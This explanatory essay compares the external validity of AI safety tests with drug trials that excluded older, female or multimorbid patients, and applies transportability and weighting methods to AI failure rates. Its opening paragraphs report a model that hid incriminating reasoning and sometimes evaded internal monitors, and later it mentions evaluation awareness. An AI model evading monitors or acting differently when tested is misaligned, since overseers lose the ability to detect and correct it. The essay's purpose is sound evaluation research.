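Developers have begun to use more realistic tests, including Anthropic's longer alignment tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI now also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use it, which closes part of the gap in testing that the long-running model exposed.

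Tasks from real work are clearly better than invented ones, although these all came from OpenAI's own staff and the overview doesn't give their length. The number of flags also depends on what the monitors can detect. The long-running model had openly described what it was doing, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the internal monitors. Flags may therefore have dropped partly because the monitors miss more misbehaviour, though most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors.

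## What harms did drug trials miss by leaving patients out?

Drug companies also test a product on selected people and then release it to a much wider group. They have done this long enough for researchers to count some of the resulting harm.

Clinical trials' eligibility criteria often exclude people who are very old, have poor kidney function, or take medicines that could interact with the drug. This protects frail people from an unproven treatment. It also makes the drug's effect easier to detect, because fewer participants fall ill for unrelated reasons. Randomly assigning participants to the drug or a placebo should make the two groups alike apart from the treatment, but it doesn't make the participants resemble the patients who will later take the drug.

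### How trial participants differ from patients

The largest gaps concern the very old. Lau, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Participation of Older Adults in Clinical Trials for New Drug Applications*, examined 166 trials with 229,558 participants. The trials supported drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2019 for seven conditions common in later life. For each age group, the researchers calculated

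participation-to-prevalence ratio = share of trial participants in the group / share of US patients in the group

People aged 75 and over made up 42.8% of Americans with the most common type of lung cancer but only 7.3% of trial participants, a ratio of 0.17 (a ratio of 1 would mean that the trials matched the patients). The ratio was 0.20 for type 2 diabetes in the same age group and 0.19 for heart failure at 80 and over. People between 60 and 75 were represented roughly in line with their share of patients, or above it. The FDA's public summaries put everyone over 65 into one category, which hides the gap.

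*Underrepresentation of Elderly People in Randomised Controlled Trials* (Konrat, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) compared 155 trials of four common drugs with the records of nearly two million French patients who took them. Only 13% of the trials had as large a share of people aged 65 or over as ordinary practice did, and only 2% had as large a share of people aged 75 or over. Most trials hadn't reported these shares, so the team estimated them from the average and spread of participants' ages.

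Women's representation varies by disease. They made up 46.8% of all the participants that Lau and colleagues counted, but 20.3% of those in heart failure trials. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* (Cheng, Li and Mao, 2026) examined 329 cancer trials behind US approvals from 2018 to 2024. It compared each group's share of participants with its share of new US cases. The ratio was 0.83 for women (in cancers that affect both sexes), 0.86 for people aged 65 and over, 0.50 for Hispanic patients and 0.26 for Black patients. Many of these trials recruit worldwide, so the ratios partly reflect where companies look for participants.

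Trials often leave out people with several illnesses too. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) covered 52 studies in cardiology, mental health and cancer. In 71% of them, the researchers concluded that the trials did not represent ordinary patients or that the differences could limit how far the results applied. Between 1.4% and 98.2% of patients would have been ineligible, depending on the disease and the criteria.

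Other illnesses affect a drug's safety partly because patients take other medicines for them. *Limiting Factors in Implementing Pharmacovigilance Principles in the Elderly* (Shah, Nagi and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which the risk of a harmful drug event rose from 13% for patients on two medicines to 82% for those on more than seven.

These figures don't show by themselves that anyone was harmed. In one of the studies that Kennedy-Martin and colleagues reviewed, at least 84.5% of heart attack patients would have been ineligible, yet the study still concluded that the populations were similar or the results applicable. A low participation ratio can also be harmless if the trial is large enough to include many older people. But in the depression trials that Lau and colleagues examined, only 13 of the 7,977 participants were over 80. Even if all 13 had taken the drug, a side effect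 that affects one in ten people of that age would have had a 25% chance of not appearing in any of them.

### The spironolactone trial

Spironolactone is an old drug that blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and excrete potassium. Blocking it helps people with heart failure, whose bodies retain too much salt and water, but also makes them retain potassium. Too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. Most people with heart failure also take an ACE inhibitor, another drug that raises potassium.

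The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested spironolactone in 1,663 patients with severe heart failure, nearly all of them on an ACE inhibitor. Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999) reported in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* that 46% of the placebo group and 35% of the spironolactone group died. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of two years, because the benefit was so clear. Serious hyperkalaemia (high blood potassium) was rare. According to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, it affected 10 patients on placebo and 14 on spironolactone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

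That reassuring result depended on which patients took part and how closely their doctors monitored them. Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, part of the drug's prescribing information, describes both. The investigators excluded anyone whose blood had more than 5.0 milliequivalents per litre of potassium or more than 2.5 milligrams per decilitre of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. The median age was 67, and the median creatinine level was 1.2. Everyone had blood tests every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that. Patients who couldn't tolerate the usual 25 mg a day took it every other day instead.

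RALES tested a low dose of spironolactone in patients who had adequate kidney function and regular blood tests. A doctor could prescribe the drug without requiring either.

### What happened in Ontario

Many doctors in Ontario began prescribing spironolactone soon after the results appeared. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over. The table covers those taking an ACE inhibitor who had recently been in hospital for heart failure.

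| Rate per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

In 2001, there were 560 more admissions for hyperkalaemia than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120). This was not a randomised experiment, so something else could have contributed, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. All three rates were stable from 1994 until 1999 and rose within about three months of publication, according to *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a teaching note from CNGE, the French college of teachers of general practice.

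Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in readmissions for heart failure or in deaths from all causes, but spironolactone could still have helped. The extra prescribing would have prevented about 13 deaths per 1,000 patients over two years if the prescription rate roughly equals the share of patients taking the drug, and if each of them got the full benefit seen in RALES, an 11-point drop in the risk of death over the same period. If patients were dying at anything like the rate in RALES, there would have been several hundred deaths per 1,000 patients, and a drop of 13 would be easy to miss in hospital statistics.

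The Ontario patients also differed from those in the RALES trial. They were 78 on average, about 13 years older, and 40% had diabetes, compared with 22% in RALES. Most had heart failure in which the heart fills poorly but pumps normally, whereas RALES accepted only people whose hearts pumped weakly. CNGE concludes that many of them could not have entered the trial. In a US study described in *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, 31% of patients given the drug exceeded the RALES limits for creatinine or potassium. The rest were within those limits, so the trial's kidney and potassium criteria probably don't account for all the harm.

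### Why a Scottish region did better

In Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 people, doctors also took up spironolactone quickly but saw no similar rise in harm. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) found that prescriptions more than doubled between early 1999 and late 2001. Yet hyperkalaemia led to two hospital admissions in the last quarter of 2001, compared with three in the first quarter of 1995. Among heart failure patients on ACE inhibitors, the rate of serious hyperkalaemia in outpatient blood tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100.

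Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring, and their figures fit this. In early 1999, 1,018 patients on spironolactone had 5,246 potassium tests, and in late 2001, 2,067 patients had 10,534. Both figures work out to about five tests per patient in six months, at least as many as RALES required. Mild hyperkalaemia became more common while serious hyperkalaemia did not, which suggests that doctors caught it early and stopped the drug or cut the dose. In the University of Dundee's *Study offers reassurance on commonly prescribed drug* (2010), Tom MacDonald, the study's senior author, also credited lower doses.

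Chance is also a possible explanation, because a region this size has few admissions, but an increase on Ontario's scale would probably have been visible. If one in six residents was over 65, it would have meant about 29 extra admissions a year, or seven per quarter. The contrast is still only moderately strong evidence for monitoring, because the Tayside study included younger patients and Wei and colleagues did not adjust for other differences.

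It is also weak evidence about the rest of Britain. *Biochemical monitoring after initiation of aldosterone antagonist therapy* covers 10,546 people in UK primary care who started spironolactone or a similar drug between 2004 and 2014. Only 31% had a blood test within two weeks of starting. About a fifth had severely reduced kidney function, and nearly a third were 80 or over.

The same problem could recur with salt substitutes, which replace some of the sodium in table salt with potassium. In a trial of 20,995 people in rural China, the substitute cut strokes by 14% and deaths by 12%, with no clear increase in serious harm from hyperkalaemia (high blood potassium). *The "FIFTY SHADOWS" of the RALES Trial* (Romero-González, Bover and colleagues, 2022) points out that the salt trial excluded people with serious kidney disease or on drugs that make the body retain potassium. The investigators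 also did not test potassium regularly, so they could have missed milder cases. Salt is sold without the kidney check that a doctor can do before prescribing a drug.

### A painkiller, a sleeping pill and an epilepsy drug

Benoxaprofen was an arthritis painkiller that more than 500,000 people in Britain took between 1980 and 1982. Its selling point was that patients needed only one dose a day, because the drug stayed in the body for a long time. *The Avoidable Scandal*, an essay on the case, reports that an early study measured how long it stayed there in 17 subjects, all healthy men aged 21 to 55, although many arthritis patients are elderly.

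Older people tend to clear such drugs more slowly. A study of a related painkiller, *naproxen pharmacokinetics in the elderly*, estimated that they might clear the active form of benoxaprofen at a quarter of the rate of younger people, if ageing affected the two drugs in similar ways. With regular doses, the average level of active drug settles at

level = dose per day / clearance per day

A patient with a quarter of the clearance would therefore have four times the drug level on the same dose. *Fatal cholestatic jaundice in elderly patients taking benoxaprofen* (Duthie, Nicholls and colleagues, July 1982) described deaths from a form of jaundice caused by blocked bile flow. The manufacturer withdrew the drug that year, after reports of more than 60 deaths.

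The early study excluded older patients and so missed how slowly they cleared benoxaprofen, and small numbers made the deaths hard to detect. Sixty deaths among 500,000 users is about one in 8,300. At that rate, a trial programme with 3,000 participants would have had a 70% chance of recording no deaths. Doctors in a single practice had almost no chance of noticing the problem. *Benoxaprofen‐adverse reactions and monitoring in general practice* (Newrick and Bainton, 1987) found no serious reactions among 172 patients. The risk to the oldest patients was presumably well above average, so a trial that concentrated on them could have detected it with far fewer people.

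Zolpidem, a sleeping pill, is a different case because women took part in the studies. In January 2013, two decades after approving it, the FDA told manufacturers to halve the recommended dose for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for the standard tablet. Women clear the drug more slowly. In studies of about 250 women and 250 men, eight hours after a 10 mg dose, 15% of the women and 3% of the men still had enough of the drug in their blood to impair their driving.

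The problem was mainly that trials of sleeping pills had concentrated on how well people slept, and that doctors had given both sexes the same dose. Exclusion and small numbers hadn't hidden women's higher zolpidem levels, which a single night was long enough to reveal. Whether the higher levels cause more accidents among women is still in dispute. Greenblatt, Harmatz and Roth argued in *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) that the evidence doesn't support a lower dose for women, which might leave some of them undertreated.

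Carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy, can cause Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a sometimes fatal reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. In *A marker for Stevens–Johnson syndrome* (2004), Chung, Hung and colleagues tested people in Taiwan for a gene variant called HLA-B\*1502. All 44 patients who had developed the syndrome on carbamazepine carried the variant, compared with 3 of 101 who had taken the drug safely and 8 of 93 people from the general population. The variant is common in parts of Asia and very rare in people of European descent. In 2007 the FDA recommended testing patients of Asian ancestry before they start the drug.

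The trials missed this harm because of their small size and the populations they enrolled. The FDA estimated the risk at 1 to 6 cases per 10,000 new users in countries with mainly white populations, and about ten times higher in some Asian countries. If nearly all the Asian cases occur in carriers, and carriers make up about 9% of the population, as in Taiwan, a carrier's risk is roughly 1–7%. A trial of 300 carriers would very probably have revealed the danger, but a trial of 300 Europeans probably would not have. Longer follow-up would have helped little, because the reaction usually appears within the first few months.

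### How common are such surprises?

In 2001, the General Accounting Office, which investigates spending and programmes for the US Congress, reported that eight of ten prescription drugs withdrawn from the US market since January 1997 had posed greater health risks to women than to men. The report doesn't establish that leaving women out of trials led to these harms, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Four of the eight drugs may have harmed more women because more women took them. The other four seemed more dangerous to women even though both sexes used them widely, but that difference doesn't show that women were missing from the trials. The sample is also small and includes only drugs that were withdrawn.

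*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn, had received a new warning of the most serious kind, or had prompted an FDA safety announcement. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

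These figures show that drugs are often approved before important risks are discovered. But they don't show how many of those risks would have been discovered sooner if the trials had included different patients. Some side effects are so rare, or take so long to develop, that even a perfectly representative trial would miss them.

### When the results carry over anyway

Leaving people out of a trial often makes less difference to a drug's relative effect than one might expect. A relative effect compares the risk with and without treatment, such as the 30% lower risk of death in RALES. That benefit appeared similar in men and women and in every age group except patients under 55, although Pfizer warns that such subgroup results need caution. *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity* (Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on patients with other illnesses.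 It analysed individual records from 120 trials with about 128,000 participants and found no evidence that drugs worked less well in people with additional illnesses. When results do change, the change can be modest. Statisticians who reweighted the HIV trial ACTG 320 to match Americans with HIV found a somewhat smaller benefit.

The relative risk of hyperkalaemia seems fairly stable too. *Hyperkalemia*, a review of the condition, cites pooled trials of more than 16,000 patients with heart failure or a recent heart attack. Hyperkalaemia occurred in 9.3% of those on spironolactone or similar drugs and 4.3% of those on placebo, about 2.2 times as many. Romero-González and colleagues cite trials of finerenone, a newer drug that blocks the same hormone, in 13,171 people with diabetes and kidney disease, where the risk was 2.1 times as high. The ratios are very close even though the drugs and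 patients differed and the trials didn't all define hyperkalaemia in the same way.

The same risk ratio can mean very different amounts of harm for different patients. A drug that multiplies risk by 2.2 raises a 1% risk by 1.2 percentage points and a 10% risk by 12. It may be worth taking for a patient at the lower risk and too dangerous for one at the higher risk.

Trial participants generally start with lower risks than ordinary patients. *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* (Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues, 2022) counted the serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital stays, in hundreds of trials for 21 conditions. It compared these counts with the number expected from the hospital admissions and deaths of ordinary patients in Wales with the same condition, age and sex. For 12 of the 21 conditions, the trials had clearly fewer events than expected,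 and the median ratio of observed to expected events was 0.60. Differences in the number of other illnesses explained only part of the gap, so trial participants seem to be healthier in ways that their age and diagnoses don't capture.

Everyone in the 120 trials had met the eligibility criteria, so the trials also contain little information about relative effects in people who were excluded because investigators expected the drug to harm them. Carbamazepine shows that a relative effect can differ enormously between groups when a single biological feature controls the reaction.

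### How far the comparison with AI holds

The spironolactone case most resembles AI testing in how safeguards were treated. RALES measured the drug together with blood tests for potassium, just as Anthropic's scores on claude.ai measure a model together with its system prompt. A company that uses the same model without that prompt is much like a doctor who prescribes spironolactone without checking potassium. In both cases, the original result may be accurate and still not apply.

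The reassuring evidence about relative effects is much harder to apply to AI. Most safety tests have no placebo group and report an absolute failure rate, the kind of figure that changed most between trials and ordinary care. Developers can compare a new model with an old one, but even the ranking of models may change with the setting, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. In medicine, shared biology gives some reason to expect that a drug that blocks a hormone in a 67-year-old will also block it in an 80-year-old. Developers have no comparably well-tested theory of why a model that behaves well in a chat should also behave well when it has access to a company's email account.

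Most AI tests are cheap and put nobody in danger, whereas adding several hundred people over 80 to a drug trial takes years and exposes them to risk. An AI developer can often rerun an existing set of prompts with a different system prompt or set of tools in a day, and repeat the test as often as it likes. Leaving out a common setting that the developer already knows about is therefore harder to excuse. This advantage over drug trials is smaller when a test requires real users, fluent expert graders or days of work by an agent.

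But AI models also change much faster than drugs. Spironolactone is the same molecule the FDA approved in 1960, so doctors can still learn from what happened in Ontario in 2001. AI developers often replace a model within months. If the first serious problem took 4.2 years to emerge, as it typically did for the drugs with safety events in the study by Downing and colleagues, few people would still be using the model. Its successors might have the same weakness or a different one, and evaluators would have to test them to find out.

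AI models also differ from drugs because attackers deliberately look for a model's weakest setting. A setting that makes up 0.01% of ordinary use may therefore account for most of the successful attacks. A drug's total harm, by contrast, depends on how many vulnerable people, such as patients with weak kidneys, happen to take it.

Drug researchers are also more open than AI developers about whom they leave out, because they publish their trials' eligibility criteria. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* listed the illnesses and medicines that had disqualified people from trials of the painkiller rofecoxib, and compared the list with the health records of arthritis patients aged 65 and over in Western Australia. Nobody could do the same with a typical system card, which describes the tests a developer ran but doesn't list the users, languages and tools those tests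 left out.

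## When can a test result be applied to a setting that was not tested?

Researchers who know which patients a drug trial left out can sometimes recalculate its result for the patients who will take the drug. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. They call the problem transportability, meaning whether a result from one population applies to another and, if so, by what calculation. They observe that earlier writers mostly listed "threats", things that can go wrong when someone applies a result elsewhere, and rarely stated the assumptions that would justify doing so.

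### Los Angeles and New York

Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures how an exposure affects health in each age group. The researchers want to know the exposure's effect in New York, where nobody has run the trial. In this example, New Yorkers are older on average, and the researchers know how old they are.

Pearl and Bareinboim start from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. They add a square marked S, which stands for whatever makes the two cities different, and draw an arrow from S to every variable that those differences might affect directly. The result is a selection diagram. Here S points only to age:

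S → age → health ← exposure

Outside a trial there would also be an arrow from age to exposure, because older people seek treatment more often, but randomisation removes it. Most importantly, the diagram has no direct arrow from S to health, because the researchers assume that a 70-year-old in New York responds to the exposure just as a 70-year-old in Los Angeles does. The only path from S to health runs through age, so among people of the same age the city makes no difference.

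In symbols, P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the probability of outcome *y* among Los Angeles residents of age *z* when researchers give them exposure *x*. The "do" distinguishes this from watching people who chose the exposure themselves. P′ stands for the same probabilities in New York, and Σ means adding up over all the age groups. The derivation has three steps:

1. P′(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P′(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P′(*z* | do(*x*)), because an overall rate is the average of the rates within groups, weighted by the size of each group.
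2. P′(*z* | do(*x*)) = P′(*z*), because the exposure can't change anyone's age.
3. P′(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) = P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*), because S affects health only through age.

Putting these together gives the transport formula:

P′(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P′(*z*)

In an invented example, the exposure makes 10% of people under 50 ill and 30% of people 50 or over. If 20% of people in Los Angeles are 50 or over, the overall rate there is 14%. If 40% of people in New York are 50 or over, the formula gives a rate of 18% for New York.

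Demographers have done this kind of arithmetic for a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim show when it goes wrong. Suppose the researchers had recorded people's language skills instead of their age. Language skills don't affect the response, but they are correlated with age, which does. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies in New York unchanged, and adjusting it for language skills would add an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting, but the Los Angeles rates for each skill level won't apply, because New Yorkers at a given level are also older than Los Angeles residents at that level.

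The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so collecting more of the same data isn't enough to determine which calculation is right. That requires knowing why the cities differ. Diagrams with many variables can take several rounds of this reasoning, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding, in any selection diagram, whether a result can be applied to the untested setting.

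### The formula for AI tests

In an AI test, the model version takes the place of the exposure, and a graded failure is the outcome. The features of the setting, such as the user, the language, the system prompt and the tools, take the place of age. The formula becomes

failure rate in use = Σ (failure rate in tests of one kind of setting × share of real use in that kind of setting)

The developer gets the failure rates from its tests and can estimate the shares from the logs of its existing products. In a test, the developer decides which model answers each prompt, so it doesn't matter that some users prefer certain models.

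Some features of a setting, which may include conversation length, are associated with failures but don't cause them. A developer might measure the failure rate in fifty-message test conversations and apply it to the fifty-message conversations in its logs. But a paid tester writes fifty messages because the job requires it, while a real user who writes fifty at three in the morning may be in a crisis. If distress causes the failures and length is only associated with distress, the failure rate in real use will differ from the rate in testing.

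Conversation length causes another problem because it depends partly on the model. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a medical version, in which *z* is something the drug changes, such as a patient's cholesterol. Step 2 of the derivation then fails, and the researchers have to weight by P′(*z* | do(*x*)), the distribution of cholesterol levels that patients in the target population would have on the drug. They can sometimes estimate this from patients there who already take the drug, but an unreleased model has no users. A sycophantic model may well keep people talking longer than its predecessor did, in which case a developer that took the share of conversations at each length from old logs would give long conversations too little weight. The number of actions an agent takes and the tools it calls also depend on the model. For all of these features, the developer needs a small live trial or a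 good simulation to estimate the new shares.

### The conditions

The formula is valid only if the failure rate within each kind of setting is the same in tests as in use. Statisticians call the equivalent condition for medical trials conditional exchangeability. According to *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs*, trial participants must be similar to the target population after researchers account for the features that change the treatment's effect.

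Several practices that developers follow for good reasons break this condition. OpenAI picks many test conversations because earlier models handled them badly, so the failure rate within almost any category will be higher in the tests than in ordinary use. Test prompts translated into formal Farsi differ from what Iranians type. Evaluation awareness also breaks the condition, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently there than in an otherwise identical setting outside the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites older examples from image recognition. Classifiers did worse on newly collected pictures than on the benchmark's own. A system that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays performed unevenly across hospitals, and there was evidence that such systems could use clues about which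 hospital an image came from.

Positivity requires that every kind of setting in the target population had some chance of being tested. Meeting this condition can make the first one harder to meet. Failure rates are more likely to match within narrow categories, such as "informal Farsi, no system prompt, web search on, tenth message", but five features with ten values each produce 100,000 categories, most of which will contain no tests. Broader categories are easier to fill but more likely to mix settings with different failure rates.

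For a test result to apply in a new setting, the system in use there must be the one that was tested. If a developer tests a model without its filters and then sells it with them, customers use a system that was not tested. Evaluators can treat a system prompt as part of the system or as part of the setting, but they must include it in one of the two. Mukundan and colleagues make a similar point about medical trials. If doctors make better diagnoses with an AI system's help, the trial supports that combination of model, doctors and working routine, not the model alone. The definition of a failure must also stay the same. An LLM judge that is stricter in Mandarin than in Hindi will produce different failure rates in the two languages even if the model behaves identically.

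Nobody can check all of these assumptions from test results. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method depends on background knowledge about where two populations might differ, and that real studies also suffer from measurement error and small samples. An evaluator who makes no assumptions would have to draw an arrow from S to every variable in the diagram, and then no test result would apply to any other setting. A selection diagram makes each assumption visible, so a critic can point to a missing arrow that they think should be there.

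### Failure rates and differences between models

A developer often wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one, and this comparison can hold in an untested setting even when the measured failure rates don't. To apply a failure rate to a new setting, the developer must account for every feature that affects how often the model fails and is more or less common there than in the tests. To apply a comparison, the developer must account only for those that change the size of the difference between the two models, which are called effect modifiers. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* states the equivalent rule for drug trials, that the average effect in a trial differs from the average effect in the target population if the two groups have a different mix of effect modifiers.

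If the new model's failure rate is *d* points lower than the old model's in every kind of setting, the average difference is *d* under any mix of settings, because their shares add up to 1. If the new model instead fails *k* times as often as the old one in every setting, the overall ratio is *k* under any mix, because *k* multiplies every term in the old model's average. These are different assumptions, so whether a feature counts as an effect modifier depends on whether the developer compares failure rates by difference or by ratio.

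| | Old model fails | New model fails | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 0.5 |
| Long conversations | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.5 |
| Tests, with 10% long conversations | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9 points | 0.5 |
| Real use, with 50% long conversations | 11% | 5.5% | 5.5 points | 0.5 |

Length changes the difference between the two models' failure rates but not the ratio. A developer that used the test results directly would badly underestimate both rates and their difference, but it would get the ratio exactly right.

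The developer can also use the ratio between the two models' failure rates to estimate how often the new model will fail. People are already using the old model, so the developer may be able to measure its failure rate through monitoring. If that rate is 11% of conversations and the ratio is 0.5, the estimate for the new model is 5.5%, even though the tests had the wrong mix. Doctors do much the same when they multiply a patient's starting risk by the relative risk from a trial.

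Applying a comparison to an untested setting requires fewer assumptions than applying a failure rate, but it works only if the ratio is stable. For AI models, there is some evidence that it is not. The ratio of Claude Sonnet 5's and Claude Opus 4.8's failure rates on single harmful requests was 1.32 on the API and 0.66 on claude.ai, so their ranking reversed.

### Weighting and the cost in precision

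With one feature, the transport formula is easy to apply by hand. With many features, statisticians usually weight the individual cases instead. Each tested case gets the weight

weight = share of the target population with these features / share of the tests with these features

The weighted average of the cases then gives the same answer as the formula. When there are too many combinations of features to count, researchers fit a statistical model that uses a case's features to predict how likely it is to come from the target population or from the tests. They then weight each case by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

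Weighting has a price, because a few rare cases end up determining much of the result. The effective sample size, a measure of how much information remains, is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the lung cancer trials that Lau and colleagues examined, people aged 75 and over made up 7.3% of participants but 42.8% of patients. To match the patients' age mix, each older participant would need a weight of about 5.9 and each younger one about 0.62. A trial of 1,000 people weighted this way would be about as precise as an unweighted trial of 350, assuming that outcomes vary about equally in both age groups. Matching several features at once usually reduces precision further.

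### The HIV trial

The best-known medical example is ACTG 320, an American trial of HIV treatment. The investigators randomly assigned 1,156 patients to take either two drugs or the same two plus indinavir, from a new class called protease inhibitors. Over about a year, 11% of the patients on two drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% of those on three.

Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, asked what the trial's result would have been among people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had estimated the number of these people, and Cole and Stuart weighted the trial's participants to match them in age, sex and race. The results are hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which patients on each treatment develop AIDS or die. A ratio of 0.5 means the rate is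 half as high with three drugs.

| | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial population | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| Weighted to match the 2006 population | 0.57 | 0.33 to 1.00 |

After weighting, the treatment still appears beneficial. The estimated benefit is slightly smaller, but the larger change is in the uncertainty. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, the interval is about 1.3 times as wide, as it would be in an unweighted trial with roughly 60% as many participants. The interval now extends to 1.00, which means no benefit, so the weighted result doesn't show a benefit as clearly as the original trial did.

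Even this result depends on the features that Cole and Stuart could match. The trial accepted only patients with 200 or fewer CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, a sign that the virus had already badly damaged their immune systems. People often have far higher counts in the early years of an infection. The trial included no such patients, so Cole and Stuart had none to give more weight to. Their estimate therefore applies to the whole 2006 population only if the three-drug treatment has the same relative benefit in people whose immune systems are still fairly healthy. The trial could not test that assumption, though later research strongly supported early treatment.

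### Settings with no tests at all

The CD4 limit violates positivity. An excluded group's share of tests is zero, so the weight formula divides by zero. The transport formula also fails for that group, because it requires a failure rate that nobody has measured.

A random sample of 1,000 conversations from a developer's logs may miss Telugu by chance, and a larger sample will fix that. If the developer uses only English prompts, however, a sample of any size will contain no Telugu. A statistical model trained on the English results will still produce a prediction for Telugu, but the prediction will be based on the model's assumptions rather than on Telugu data.

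What can the developer conclude without any assumptions about the untested settings? Let *u* again be the share of use in those settings, and let *r* be the failure rate in the rest. The model might never fail in the untested settings, or it might fail every time. The overall failure rate is therefore somewhere between

(1 − *u*) × *r* and (1 − *u*) × *r* + *u*

The width of this range is *u*, however precisely the developer knows *r*.

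Test results bound the difference between two models less tightly than they bound one model's failure rate. In the untested settings, the new model might always fail where the old one never does, or the reverse. If the tests show a difference of *d*, and *u* is the share of use in untested settings, the overall difference could be anywhere from (1 − *u*) × *d* − *u* to (1 − *u*) × *d* + *u*. This range is twice as wide as the range for one model's failure rate. Without assumptions about the untested settings, the tests can show which model is safer overall only if the size of *d* is greater than *u*/(1 − *u*). Comparisons carry over more easily than single failure rates only because it is often reasonable to assume that a difference or ratio is stable across settings.

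A wide range can still be useful. Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether the planned action would be justified at every point in the range. For example, a developer might release a model for drafting birthday messages even if the upper limit were correct, but refuse to let the same model handle prescriptions without a pharmacist.

### Narrowing the range with stated assumptions

Both ends of the range are extreme, since few models fail every time in any ordinary setting. In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator states a less extreme assumption, calculates the result, and varies the assumption to see how much the result changes.

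One possible assumption is that the model fails at most *k* times as often in the untested settings as in the tested ones. As long as *k* × *r* is no more than 1, the highest possible overall rate is

*r* × (1 + *u* × (*k* − 1))

It is often more useful to work backwards. If *T* is the highest failure rate that the developer is willing to accept, and *r* is below it, the limit is reached when

*k* = 1 + (*T*/*r* − 1)/*u*

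The developer then has to judge whether the untested settings could plausibly be that much worse. This is much easier to argue about than whether the tests are "representative", because past results give some idea of how large *k* can get. They don't always justify a small *k*. GPT-5.2 failed on direct harmful chemistry requests 36 times as often inside the DrugAgent scaffold as by itself, so an evaluator who tested only the bare model and assumed a *k* of ten would have set it far too low.

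*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* covers the case where researchers have measured the effect in every group but don't know how large the groups are in the target population. The simplest version of the analysis assumes that the effect changes in a straight line with the modifier. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 4 points in patients without diabetes and by 1 point in patients with it. If *p* is the share of patients with diabetes, the average benefit is 4 − 3*p* points. A researcher who knows only that *p* is between 20% and 40% can conclude that the average benefit is between 2.8 and 3.4 points.

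OpenAI could test how a model treats a fourteen-year-old whom ChatGPT has mistaken for an adult, but it can't know exactly what share of users are in that position. It could still report the overall failure rate for a range of plausible shares. The resulting range of failure rates would probably be narrow enough to be useful, because OpenAI would have tested the model's behaviour and would be guessing only at the share.

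### Does open-ended conversation have a distribution?

All these calculations assume a definite mix of target settings. Mukundan and colleagues doubt that one exists for open-ended conversation with a language model. A user's next message depends on the user's goal, the model's last reply, the app's design and the task at hand. Earlier messages alone aren't enough to identify the process that produces later ones. It is always possible to define a probability distribution over every possible input, but future conversations may not follow it. The researchers argue that a benchmark average is not a defensible guarantee for future use when nobody can justify the link between the tests and that use.

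They think evaluators may well be able to defend a distribution of cases for a narrow routine, such as summarising one hospital's discharge notes. In other settings, they think tests of particular scenarios can support narrower claims. They want regulators to require an explicit statement of the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions to which a result applies, with evidence connecting the tests to those limits.

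Developers can also measure the mix of uses directly. A company with hundreds of millions of users knows in detail what people did with its product last month. Next month will probably be similar, and the company can check afterwards. But the mix does change, as the rapid growth in non-work use of ChatGPT showed, and a new feature could presumably change it much faster.

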